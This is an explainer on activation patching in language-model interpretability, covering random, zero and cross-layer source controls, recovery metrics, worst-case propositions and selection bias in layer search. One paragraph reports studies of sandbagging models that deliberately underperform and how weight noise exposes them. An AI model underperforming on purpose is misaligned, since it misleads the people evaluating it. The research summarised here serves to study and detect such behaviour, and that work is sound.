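# Random, Zero and Cross-Layer Source Controls in Activation Patching

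## How activation patching works and where the source comes in

Activation patching is a technique for studying the inside of a neural network. An experimenter runs a model on one input and saves an intermediate vector, then runs the model on a second input and replaces the vector at the matching place with the saved one. A change in the output is evidence that the place matters to the behaviour under study. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which parts of a trained network do what, and researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis are other names for it or for close variants.

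Many experiments pair a clean run, in which the model answers correctly, with a failing run, in which it answers wrongly, and copy a state from the clean run into the failing one. The experimenter chooses both a site (the layer, token and component to patch) and a source (where the inserted vector comes from). A clean patch tries only one source, and some other vector at the same site might repair the answer just as often. A repaired answer is therefore not enough to show that the copied state held what the failing run lacked.

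### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the open model Llama3-8B. Each layer has two parts: attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector and leave the old content in the sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For the token at position $i$, the state after layer $\ell$ is

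$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. The attention term depends on the previous layer's states at positions 1 to $i$ and never on later positions. Researchers call $h$ a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

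Because the residual stream is a sum, overwriting it at one token after layer 14 replaces everything the embedding and all layers up to 14 contributed there with everything another run had accumulated at that point. Patching the output of a single head or MLP replaces much less.

### One patch, step by step

In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026), a model solves an arithmetic word problem correctly but gives a wrong number when the prompt also contains a misleading riddle. One patch in this setting works as follows.

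1. Run the model on the plain problem, check that the answer is right, and store the vector that leaves the chosen layer at the last token of the prompt.
2. Run the hijacked prompt without interference and check that the answer is wrong.
3. Attach a hook to the chosen layer. A hook is a short function that the software calls whenever the layer finishes, and it can alter the layer's output before anything else receives it.
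4. Run the hijacked prompt again. At its last token, the hook discards the layer's vector and returns the stored one.
5. Let the remaining layers process the substitute and let the model write out its answer. A script compares the final number with the correct one.

A patch replaces the old vector, whereas steering methods usually add a direction to it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), for instance, overwrites an attention head's output at one position with a saved output, while all other heads, all other positions and all MLPs run unmodified. The source and target positions need not match. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes states from positions in a run that reasons step by step and writes them into the last position of a run that answers directly.

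Tai's patches last for the first $K$ generated tokens. Huang (2026) explains in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that the last prompt position predicts the first output token, which then becomes the input position for predicting the second. So $K=1$ patches only the last prompt token, while $K=4$ also patches the first three tokens of the answer. The hook needs an explicit stop because generation calls the layer again for every new token. The code behind *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) modifies only the pass over the prompt; otherwise the hook would apply the saved prompt states to each generated token.

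### What the patch leaves alone

A 32-layer model produces 6,400 residual-stream states on a 200-token prompt, counting one per token per layer. A patch with $K=1$ overwrites one of them.

The other states matter because of how attention works. For each token and layer, the model computes a key and a value, two vectors that let later tokens draw on that token, and the software stores them in the KV cache. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a patch at the last prompt token leaves the keys and values of all earlier tokens as the failing run computed them, at every layer. At the patched token itself, the keys and values up to and including the patched layer are also unchanged, because the model computed them before the hook fired. The patch changes everything above the patched layer at that position, and then whatever the generated tokens take from it.

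The layers above the patch can therefore still attend to the whole failing prompt, including both the arithmetic problem and the riddle. A clean vector enters this context, as would a vector of zeros. Huang cautions that although the last position has access to the entire prefix, its state does not necessarily faithfully compress every fact in that prefix.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied the cache from a fine-tuned model into the original model. Habits such as answering in German generally transferred, but capabilities such as extracting structured records mostly did not. In a test of the misalignment induced by training on bad medical advice, a Qwen2.5 model with the whole cache patched gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model and 0% for the original. This shows that the stored states of earlier tokens can steer an answer,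 but it is only indirect evidence about hijacked prompts, because Loos and Eberle swapped caches between two models and not between two prompts. Whether the patch included the last prompt token made a substantial difference to traits such as misalignment.

### Formulas and a small example

In Tai's set-up, the patch acts on the chosen layer at each of the first $K$ generation steps:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} \leftarrow v_t \qquad (t = 1, \dots, K)$$

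Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the state the model computes for itself at step $t$, and $v_t$ is the inserted vector. From step $K+1$ onward the hook changes nothing. The formula leaves the source of $v_t$ open. Besides the clean state of the same problem, it can be:

- a random source, a randomly drawn vector matched to the clean state in some property such as standard deviation;
- a zero source, a vector of zeros;
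- a cross-layer source, a state from the same problem's clean run but from a different layer.

A state from a clean run on another problem, a cross-problem source, is a further option.

For problem $j$ and source $s$, let $r_j$ be 1 if the patched run ends in the correct answer and 0 if it does not. Over $n$ failing cases, the recovery rate and the source contrast are

$$p_s(\ell,K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j(\ell,K,s), \qquad D_s(\ell,K) = p_{\text{clean}}(\ell,K) - p_s(\ell,K)$$

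Suppose an experimenter has 20 problems that the model solves in the clean run and fails in the hijacked one. Without a patch, recovery is zero by construction. Patching from the clean source repairs 12 of the 20, so $p_{\text{clean}}$ is 60%. Patching from a random source at the same layer and token repairs 9, or 45%, so the contrast $D_{\text{rand}}$ is 15 percentage points. Because both sources were tested on the same problems, the experimenter can also compare the results problem by problem. Suppose 7 problems recovered under both sources, 5 under the clean source only and 2 under the random source only. The clean source then has a net advantage of 5 minus 2, or 3 problems out of 20, even though it repaired 12.

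The recovery rate counts only answers that flip. For partial effects, researchers use a continuous score, usually a margin $M$: the logit or log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a specified wrong one. They then normalise it by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{failing}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{failing}}}$$

An $R$ of 1 means full restoration and 0 means no change. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, computes $M$ over all the tokens of each answer and leaves $R$ unclipped. Leaving it unclipped is sensible because values above 1 or below 0 are real outcomes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a patch can overshoot the clean behaviour or push the model the other way. Subtracting a control's average $R$ from the clean average gives a source contrast on this scale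 too.

A patch can improve the margin without supplying any information about the right answer, which matters a good deal for source controls. Suppose $M$ is +4 in the clean run and −6 in the failing run. A patch that destroys the model's preference between the two answers, making them equally likely, brings $M$ to 0 and gives an $R$ of 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this false positive and advise checking the scores of the individual answers as well. They still trust the logit difference most, and consider all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy better for confirming a hypothesis than for searching for one.

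Probability on its own has a different fault, in that it can miss components that work against the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". In the failing runs the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so a component that works against it could lower that probability by 0.03 at most. Earlier work had found two such heads in GPT-2 small, and probability missed one of them, while the logit difference detected both.

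### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching states from the clean run into the failing run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching from the failing run into the clean run tests whether the clean states being replaced are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, respectively, and stress that they are not symmetric.

A component C may need both A and B to be intact to give the right output. In that case, copying only A's clean activation into the failing run does not restore the output, because B is still wrong, and copying only B's fails for the same reason. Damaging either one in the clean run breaks the output. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either one fixes the output, and damaging just one in the clean run does no harm.

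In their toy model, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron maps the combination to "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings as necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because a neuron output saved from the clean run already reflects clean versions of everything below it. A clean patch at a late layer can therefore succeed even if the decisive computation happened much earlier. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a patch can also fail at a site that is involved, because the clean value does not fit the failing context, the model has redundant circuits, or the information is spread over several places.

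All the source controls defined above run in the denoising direction. A zero-source control therefore differs from zero ablation, an older technique that inserts the same vector. Zero ablation writes zeros into a clean run to test whether the correct behavior breaks, whereas a zero-source control writes them into a failing run to test whether it returns. If it does return, the inserted vector is "sufficient" only in combination with everything the patch left unchanged.

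### Origins of the method

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced the technique to language-model research in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, using a framework from causal inference. Given "The nurse said that", one of their models assigned probabilities of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she"; after "The man said that", it assigned 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure how much of this shift passed through a given component, they kept the nurse prompt and set the component to the value it takes under the man prompt. They called the resulting change the indirect effect. On a set of pronoun sentences, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

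Two years later Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the clean, corrupted and restored runs that are now standard. Their prompts stated facts, such as where the Space Needle is. They corrupted the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restored one hidden state at a time to its clean value. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, raised it by an average of 8.7. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts at that token. That conclusion is now disputed, for example by *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026).

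### Noise in the input and noise in the patch

Meng and colleagues added random noise to the input, before the first layer, to make the run fail, and then patched in an ordinary clean state. In a random-source control, the run has already failed for some other reason, such as a misleading riddle, and the experimenter patches in a random vector instead of a clean state.

Zhang and Nanda's best-known comparison is between adding noise to the input and token replacement, in which the failing prompt is a normal sentence with a key word exchanged, for example "The Colosseum is in" for "The Eiffel Tower is in". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, input noise produced a clear peak of MLP effects around layer 16. With token replacement the peak was barely visible, and across settings it was two to five times lower than with noise. Patching several neighbouring layers together also makes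 the peaks in such plots sharper. Windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects of the same layers patched singly.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states unlike those that occur in normal operation. On the John-and-Mary sentences, the heads that copy the right name into the answer normally give that name an average attention of 0.58. With noise in the input, they split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the clean values of the heads that guide the attention of these copying heads fully recovered the normalised logit difference after token replacement (1.04), but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and in some arithmetic tasks token replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. They recommend replacing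 tokens wherever a suitable counterpart exists.

They extend the concern to any method that gives a layer unfamiliar input, including ablation, and patching in a random vector could clearly do this too. But they patched in only vectors from the clean run, so their ratios don't estimate how often a random vector would repair a failing run.

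## Why recovery under a clean patch does not show what the patch carried

A patch brings in a new vector and removes the failing one, and either change could repair the answer. Recovery alone therefore does not show that the clean state supplied what the failing run was missing, although researchers usually infer this. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes patching as a test of whether the clean state "carries the information that the corrupted run lost", but it also recommends patching unrelated states as a control, which helps separate the effects of the two changes.

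### Three explanations of a repaired answer

In the earlier example, the patch is applied at the last token of an arithmetic problem with a misleading riddle. If the model then answers correctly, at least three explanations fit the result.

- The clean state carried content specific to the problem, such as its quantities, an intermediate result or the answer itself.
- It carried something that any correct run has at that depth, whatever the problem. With $K=1$, the patched position predicts only the first of up to 300 generated tokens in Tai's experiments, so the useful content might be no more than a tendency to open with a worked solution and ignore the riddle.
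- It carried nothing useful. Removing the failing state was enough, and the layers above, which can still attend to the prompt, worked out the answer from the problem itself.

Evidence that a patch carries problem-specific content sometimes holds up under a strict control. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of prompts that override a word's usual meaning, patched three token positions at once in five models. States from the same item gave a normalised recovery $R$ near or above 1, while states from different items gave a negative average, leaving the model further from the right answer than no patch. However, the clean and failing prompts differ at some of the patched positions, so an early patch there is almost the same as editing the prompt. The item-specific content may therefore be little more than the clean prompt's words at those positions.

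Another test for specific content is whether the patched model gives the answer of the donor, the run that supplied the state. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) used problems defined by three quantities, N, B and D, and paired problems that differed only in D. Patching the keys and values that one layer reads from D's position made the model give the donor's exact answer in 81%, 79% and 43% of cases, depending on the random seed. Patches along the full route had this effect only when the donor differed in D, not in N or B. A clean patch from the same problem cannot provide this evidence, because the donor's answer is also the correct answer.

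Even a patch that shifts the model towards the donor's answer may not have transferred the donor's computation. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore adds donors that share the answer but reach it by a different computation. If these donors shift the model just as far, the patch has only made the answer string more likely and has not transferred a computation.

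*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* tests for content common to all correct runs by taking the donor state from a prompt that follows the same rule, with the same number of examples, but uses entirely different tokens. Any repair that remains must come from content that does not depend on the particular tokens. Tai also reports suggestive evidence of shared content. In one setting, a single donor state, reused for every problem, repaired almost as many cases as the matching clean states did.

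Evidence that removal alone can be enough for recovery comes from arithmetic mistakes. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, collected problems that a model solved in their original wording but failed after a harmless edit, such as new character names or "5 dollars" in place of "$5". They tried to repair 60 failures per model in two ways, by copying in clean hidden states at the tokens that differed and by setting the output of one attention or MLP sublayer to zero.

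| Model | Clean states | One attention sublayer zeroed | One MLP sublayer zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

In Qwen, deleting an MLP's output repaired nearly half of the failures, while correct states repaired none. This comparison overstates the effect of deletion, because Han and colleagues count a case as repaired if zeroing worked at any of Qwen's 28 layers. The average case recovered at 2.15 layers, so zeroing the MLP at a random layer would have repaired about 8%. That is still more than the correct states repaired, even though zeros carry no information about the problem. Han and colleagues conclude that a sublayer whose removal fixes the answer was helping to cause the failure. Their data are equally consistent with some of these answers being close calls that almost any disturbance could change.

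### Two models that clean patches cannot tell apart

Tai proves that a sharp peak in clean recovery at one layer is not evidence that the clean state does better than a random vector at that layer. The peak is therefore not evidence for the much stronger claim that the clean state carries specific content.

The proof needs a practical margin $\delta$, the smallest source contrast that the experimenter decides in advance to treat as important. Let $\delta$ be 25 percentage points, and consider two models with these recovery rates:

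| | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, clean source | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Model B, clean source | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Model A, random source | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B, random source | 10% | 60% | 30% |

An experimenter who patches only from the clean source selects layer 14 in both models. The random-source contrast at that layer is 60 − 20 = 40 points in model A, above the 25-point margin, and 60 − 60 = 0 points in model B. The clean recovery rates are the same in both models, so any deterministic rule that uses only those rates to decide whether the contrast exceeds the margin must give the same answer for both. That answer is wrong for one of the models, so the rule's worst-case error is 1.

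Tossing a coin helps only a little. Suppose the rule declares "above" with probability $q$. It errs on model B with probability $q$ and on model A with probability $1-q$, and

$$\max(q,\,1-q) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the worst-case error of a randomised rule is at least 1/2. A fair coin achieves exactly that, which means that the best possible rule in the worst case ignores the clean results altogether.

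Tai's Proposition 1 states this for any set of layers and any clean recovery profile. At the selected layer, one model has a random-source recovery equal to $p_{\text{clean}}$, and the other has $p_{\text{clean}} - \delta'$, with $\delta'$ larger than $\delta$ but no larger than $p_{\text{clean}}$. More clean patches would not improve the rule, because it already uses the exact clean recovery rates. Sample size starts to matter when the experimenter runs random patches, which Tai covers in a separate theorem.

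Tai states in Corollary 1 that, for every positive margin, an experimenter must patch at least one non-clean source at a site to label it by its source contrast. This is slightly too broad, because the corollary needs the proposition's assumption that clean recovery exceeds the margin. If the clean source repairs only 20% of cases, its advantage over a random source cannot exceed 20 points, because a recovery rate cannot fall below zero. The label "below 25 points" is then correct without any control, but it is uninformative because it would be correct for any clean state.

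The proof is simple and shows that measuring one quantity does not fix the value of another. It is also a worst-case result. Models A and B are tables of recovery rates, not trained networks, and the proof does not estimate how often real networks resemble B. A researcher who knows from past experiments that random vectors almost never repair a certain kind of failure could reasonably guess that a network resembles A, but that knowledge would itself come from patching random vectors.

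Research suggests that this ambiguity also arises in real networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and found several circuits, or sets of components, that each reproduced the network's behaviour with zero error. Several algorithms also matched the internal computation perfectly under interventions. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The paper also bears directly on source controls, because replacing the same neurons' values with zeros and with values resampled from elsewhere led to completely conflicting conclusions about what those neurons did.

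*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts such results in a general framework. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper separates two easily confused faults. Several incompatible explanations may fit the same data, or the quantity measured may not be the one that the claim is about. Concluding from the recovery rate under a clean patch that the patched state held the missing content involves both faults. Part of the remedy is to compare each finding with an explicit null model, such as the same network with randomised weights. A source control applies this idea on a smaller scale by changing only the inserted vector and keeping the network, site and cases the same.

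### Does each control measure what its name suggests?

Tai labels each patched site on three axes:

| Axis | Control source | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Random | $D_{\text{rand}}$ |
| Magnitude | Zero | $D_{\text{zero}}$ |
| Layer | Cross-layer | $D_{\text{cross}}$ |

On the identity axis, for example, a site is "identity-light" if the whole confidence interval for $D_{\text{rand}}$ is at or below the margin. A site is "layer-sensitive" if the whole confidence interval for $D_{\text{cross}}$ is above zero.

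None of the three control sources can stand in for another (Proposition 2). Suppose that clean patches repair 60% of cases, random ones 55% and zeros 30%. Cross-layer patches might repair 20%, for a contrast of 40 points, or 60%, for a contrast of zero. The first three rates are compatible with both. The same holds whichever source the experimenter leaves out, because any four recovery rates can occur together in a table of outcomes, for instance one in which the outcomes under the four sources are independent. Applying the argument of Proposition 1 to the missing source then gives two models with opposite labels on that source's axis.

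The proposition is correct, but close to true by definition. Tai defines the layer label as a statement about $D_{\text{cross}}$, which nobody can know without running the cross-layer patch. The same proof would show that a vector of ones, which no one thinks worth testing, is necessary for a "ones axis" defined by the contrast with it. The proposition gives a sound reporting rule, that an experimenter who skipped a control should not assign its label, but it does not show that the three axes measure identity, magnitude and layer.

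There is good reason to doubt that random, zero and cross-layer controls cleanly isolate what a clean patch carried. A random vector with the same standard deviation as the clean state lacks the content of the problem and everything else that a correct run has at that depth. If the clean state recovers more than the random vector, the useful content may be specific to the problem or common to all correct runs, though the word "identity" suggests only problem-specific content. A zero vector differs from the clean state in length and also has no direction. A state from another layer of the same clean run may hold much of the same content, since the residual stream carries earlier content forward, so finding that the clean state recovers no more than this control does not show that the content was unimportant.

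A clean state from another problem would be the best source for separating problem-specific content from general content. Tai tests such states in one setting but gives them no axis. By the logic of Proposition 2, a fourth axis for them would be just as "necessary" as the other three. Tai does caution that a large contrast is "not by itself a proof of semantic mediation", that is, of the repair working through the meaning of the inserted state.

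### Why zero is the wrong baseline

These experiments include only failing cases, and an identical run gives an identical wrong answer, so recovery without a patch is zero by construction. Any recovery looks like an achievement against this baseline, which does not measure how many answers would change if something disturbed the model and made it answer afresh.

Let $q_j$ be the probability that a disturbance carrying no information about the answer leads to a correct answer on case $j$. The expected recovery from disturbance alone, over $n$ admitted cases, is

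$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j$$

Suppose 60 of 100 admitted failures are firm, with $q_j$ at 5%, and the other 40 are close calls, with $q_j$ at 50%. The disturbance then repairs 3 + 20 = 23 cases on average. If a clean patch repairs 40, its advantage is 40 points over no patch but only 17 over a disturbance without content. A table that lists only the clean patch and the unpatched run omits this 23% baseline.

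Selection favors problems on which the model's answer flips easily. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time under any small change of wording, with or without a riddle. The problem then has a one-in-four chance of coming out right in the clean run and wrong in the failing one, which would put it in the experiment as a "hijacked" case even though the riddle had no effect on it.

Such problems seem to be common in the models researchers have used for this work. Han and colleagues found that harmless edits turned a right answer into a wrong one on 28.8% of 677 problems in Qwen2.5-7B, 33.5% in Llama-3-8B and 45.1% in Mistral-7B. A misleading riddle changes the prompt far more than "5 dollars" does, so some of the failures that follow it may be due to ordinary sensitivity to wording rather than the riddle's content.

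A model can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and should in theory produce the same output every time. They varied only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and hence the rounding errors. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another, and the two answers diverged from there. Across 12 hardware settings with 16-bit arithmetic, the accuracy of one reasoning model on a set of competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points.

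For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that Tai patched, the figure was only 0.83 points on a more standard mathematics benchmark. Rounding alone would therefore give a low floor there, although flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy score. Overwriting a whole hidden state is a much larger disturbance than a rounding error.

Program repair offers a close parallel. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave small code models up to eight rounds to fix programs that had failed. The models were shown the failed program with feedback from running it, shown it with a placebo in place of the feedback, or asked to try again without seeing it. Pass rates with real feedback were 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with the placebo at the three model sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Retrying without seeing the failed program gave the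 highest pass rate for the two smaller models and was statistically level with the best method for the largest. Anyone who had tested only the feedback would have seen many failed programs repaired and might well have credited the feedback.

How much performance a disturbance restores depends on what it disrupts. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) found that random noise in the weights often raised the scores of deliberately underperforming models, while normal models gained little. But *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad et al., 2026) found that noise recovered little in models whose training had suppressed the ability itself. As Tice and colleagues point out, noise has to disrupt the underperformance more than the skill being tested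 in order to raise scores.

A random or zero vector used as a control in a patching experiment has to remove the wrong answer and still leave the model able to do the arithmetic. A control that disrupts the arithmetic will correct few wrong answers and make the clean source look better than it is, so how an experimenter builds the control affects the experiment's conclusion as much as the decision to run one.

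## Choosing the cases, the layer and the score before running controls

Before comparing sources, an experimenter must choose the problems, the layer to patch, the number of tokens to patch and the scoring method. Making any of these choices on the data used for the comparison can favour the clean source. Tai therefore works in three stages. The select stage uses clean patches alone to find a layer and patch length at which they work. The freeze stage fixes both. The audit stage then runs the random, zero and cross-layer controls at that one layer, on different problems.

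### Admitting the cases

Tai includes a problem only if the model answers it correctly without the hijack and incorrectly with it. The few-shot hijack shows the model worked examples with wrong answers, the puzzle hijack mixes in a misleading riddle, and the sycophancy hijack opens with a user's confident, mistaken claim. Testing these three hijacks on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, gives six combinations. Most of the problems come from GSM8K, a standard set of arithmetic word problems.

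To collect 100 cases per model for the puzzle hijack, Tai scanned 236 problems with Qwen, which solved 187 in the clean run, and 404 with Llama, which solved 303. The riddle therefore misled Qwen on 53% of the problems it could solve and Llama on 33%. The recovery rates cover only these misled cases, so a rate of 40% in one model is not directly comparable with 40% in the other.

Which cases are admitted also depends on the script that reads the answers. For an audit on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, Tai changed the script to ignore degree signs, kept 40 of the 50 earlier cases and replaced the other 10.

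It is sensible to rerun every failing prompt without a patch, using the same software and settings as the patched runs, and drop any case the model now answers correctly. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, repeated their unpatched runs on 59 code-analysis tasks and got identical text every time, so they could attribute later changes to the intervention. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* does not filter cases this way. It patches all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, although one of its models answers 8.7% of them correctly without a patch.

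### Searching over layers and patch lengths

Tai's sweep covers every other layer plus the last one, which makes 15 layers in Qwen and 17 in Llama, with patch lengths $K$ of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The test statistic is the spread, the gap between the best and the worst layer:

$$\text{spread}_K = \max_\ell\, p_{\text{clean}}(\ell,K) - \min_\ell\, p_{\text{clean}}(\ell,K)$$

A large spread between layers can arise by chance. If clean patches truly repaired 30% of cases at all 15 layers, and the outcomes were independent, sampling error on 30 cases would put the best layer about 29 percentage points above the worst on average. Tai uses a permutation test to allow for this. The test shuffles the layers at which each problem recovered but keeps the problem's overall tendency to recover. It repeats this 5,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data give a spread as large as the real one.

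The test takes the maximum and minimum over all layers in each shuffle, which accounts for the search over layers. To account for the search over five patch lengths, Tai multiplies each p-value by five (a Bonferroni correction) and requires the result to be at most 0.05.

| Model and hijack | Cases | Spread at K=1 (points) | Corrected p at best K | Held-out gap (points) | Same best layer in both halves |
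|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, few-shot | 19 | 32 | 0.156 (K=4) | +5.5 | 51.7% |
| Qwen, puzzle | 30 | 57 | <0.001 (K=1) | +32.6 | 33.3% |
| Qwen, sycophant | 30 | 13 | 0.101 (K=16) | −6.4 | 0.0% |
| Llama, few-shot | 30 | 57 | <0.001 (K=1) | +45.1 | 0.0% |
| Llama, puzzle | 30 | 40 | <0.001 (K=1) | +17.7 | 49.3% |
| Llama, sycophant | 30 | 7 | 0.485 (K=16) | 0.0 | 7.9% |

Three of the six combinations pass at $K=1$ and would still pass after further correction for testing all six. Passing shows only that clean recovery depends on the layer, since the test uses no source other than the clean one.

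The last two columns come from a second check. Tai split the cases into random halves 5,000 times. Each time, Tai used one half to select a "band", Tai's term for every layer with a recovery rate of at least 30%, and the other half to compare recovery inside and outside the band. The gaps for the three successful combinations were +32.6, +45.1 and +17.7 points. All three intervals lie above zero, though the one for Llama with the puzzle hijack starts at only +4.0.

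### Why a band is a safer claim than a single layer

In the three combinations that passed, the two halves had the same best layer in only 0% to 49.3% of splits. The band was much more consistent across splits, so Tai claims a band rather than a single layer.

These agreement figures probably exaggerate the instability. The two halves come from one fixed set of cases, so if two layers repair equally many cases overall, a layer that leads in the first half must trail by the same amount in the second. Two fresh samples would agree more often. But the low agreement suggests that several layers were nearly tied, and if they were, there is little basis for naming one of them as the location.

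The best layer also changed with numerical precision. In Tai's main sweep, which stored the model's weights in 4 bits, Qwen's best layer for the puzzle hijack was layer 26, with 60% recovery. In 16-bit arithmetic, the best was layer 20, with 47%, and layer 26 fell to 30%. Layers 18, 20, 22, 26 and 27 reached the 30% threshold, but layer 24 reached only 23%. The band of useful layers is thus in the later part of the network, and it can have gaps.

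Other methods of locating computations are also unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small and found that the effect of one connection varied widely between inputs of the same kind. They also resampled their datasets 100 times and reran the circuit search, which often produced quite different circuits. They recommend routinely reporting the results of such resampling. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also treats a circuit's dependence on the chosen dataset as a problem in its own right.

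In Tai's experiments, a claim about a band of layers means that each of several layers, patched alone, repairs a fair share of cases. It does not mean that the layers work together, which is how Zhang and Nanda would interpret the result of patching them all at once. The audit that follows tests only one layer, so a source contrast found at layer 26 may not hold at layer 20.

The band also isn't necessarily where the model does the arithmetic. Layer 27 is Qwen's last, so no later layer can read a state patched in there, and with $K=1$ the patch can change only the first token of the answer. Such patches still repaired 40% of cases in the 16-bit sweep, so starting the answer with the clean run's first token was enough in those cases.

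### How selection inflates the clean source

Suppose an experimenter picks the layer with the highest clean recovery and then tests a random source at that layer on the same cases. The clean rate was the highest partly through luck, and the random rate had no such luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If $m$ layers have the same true recovery rate $p$ and independent outcomes, the best observed rate on $n$ cases is on average about

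$$p + c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal draws, about 1.16 for 5 layers and 1.74 for 15. With $p$ at 45% and 30 cases, the best of 15 layers shows about 61% recovery. A random source that is exactly as good as the clean one would show 45%, and the clean source would seem to have a 16-point advantage. With only five layers in contention, the false advantage is still about 11 points. Real layers give correlated results, which reduces the effect. Testing both sources on new cases removes it.

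*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls the general error circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it.

Tai's results for Qwen with the puzzle hijack, all at layer 26 with $K=1$, look like an instance:

| Set of cases | Number | Clean source | Random source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design set, used to choose the layer | 30 | 60% | not reported |
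| Check with a reused donor state | 31 | 61% | 39% |
| Rerun at the fixed layer | 100 | 47% | not reported |
| Audit | 100 | 40% | 42% |

The clean source repaired 19 of the 31 cases in the donor check and 18 of 30 in the design set, which suggests that these were largely the same cases. In the donor check, it repaired 7 more cases than the random source, a lead of about 22 points. On the 100 audit cases, it trailed the random source by 2 points. The clean source's repair rate fell 21 points between the donor check and the audit cases, while the random source's rate hardly changed, as one would expect if selection had inflated only the clean rate.

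The evidence is not conclusive. On 31 cases the sampling error of the gap is roughly ±23 points, so chance alone could just about explain the change. Layer selection can't explain the fall from 47% to 40%, since Tai had already fixed the layer both times, and 7 points is about one standard error for two separate samples of 100. Llama with the puzzle hijack shows no decline, with clean rates of about 40%, 39% and 45% in the three stages. But for Llama with the few-shot hijack, Tai reports that the gap between clean and random was again smaller on 100 cases than in a pilot on 30.

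Li and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for the place where a false appeal to authority changes a model's answer. They scanned 144 sites (six layers by 24 token positions), using 33 cases in which the appeal had changed the answer and 33 matched cases in which it had not. They found a site where clean patches restored more of the margin in the changed cases than in the matched ones. This difference became negative when they patched the selected sites together, and when they tested sites on cases outside the selection sample. They caution against reading much into the negative values, because they had clipped the restoration score between 0 and 1 and its denominator varied between cases.

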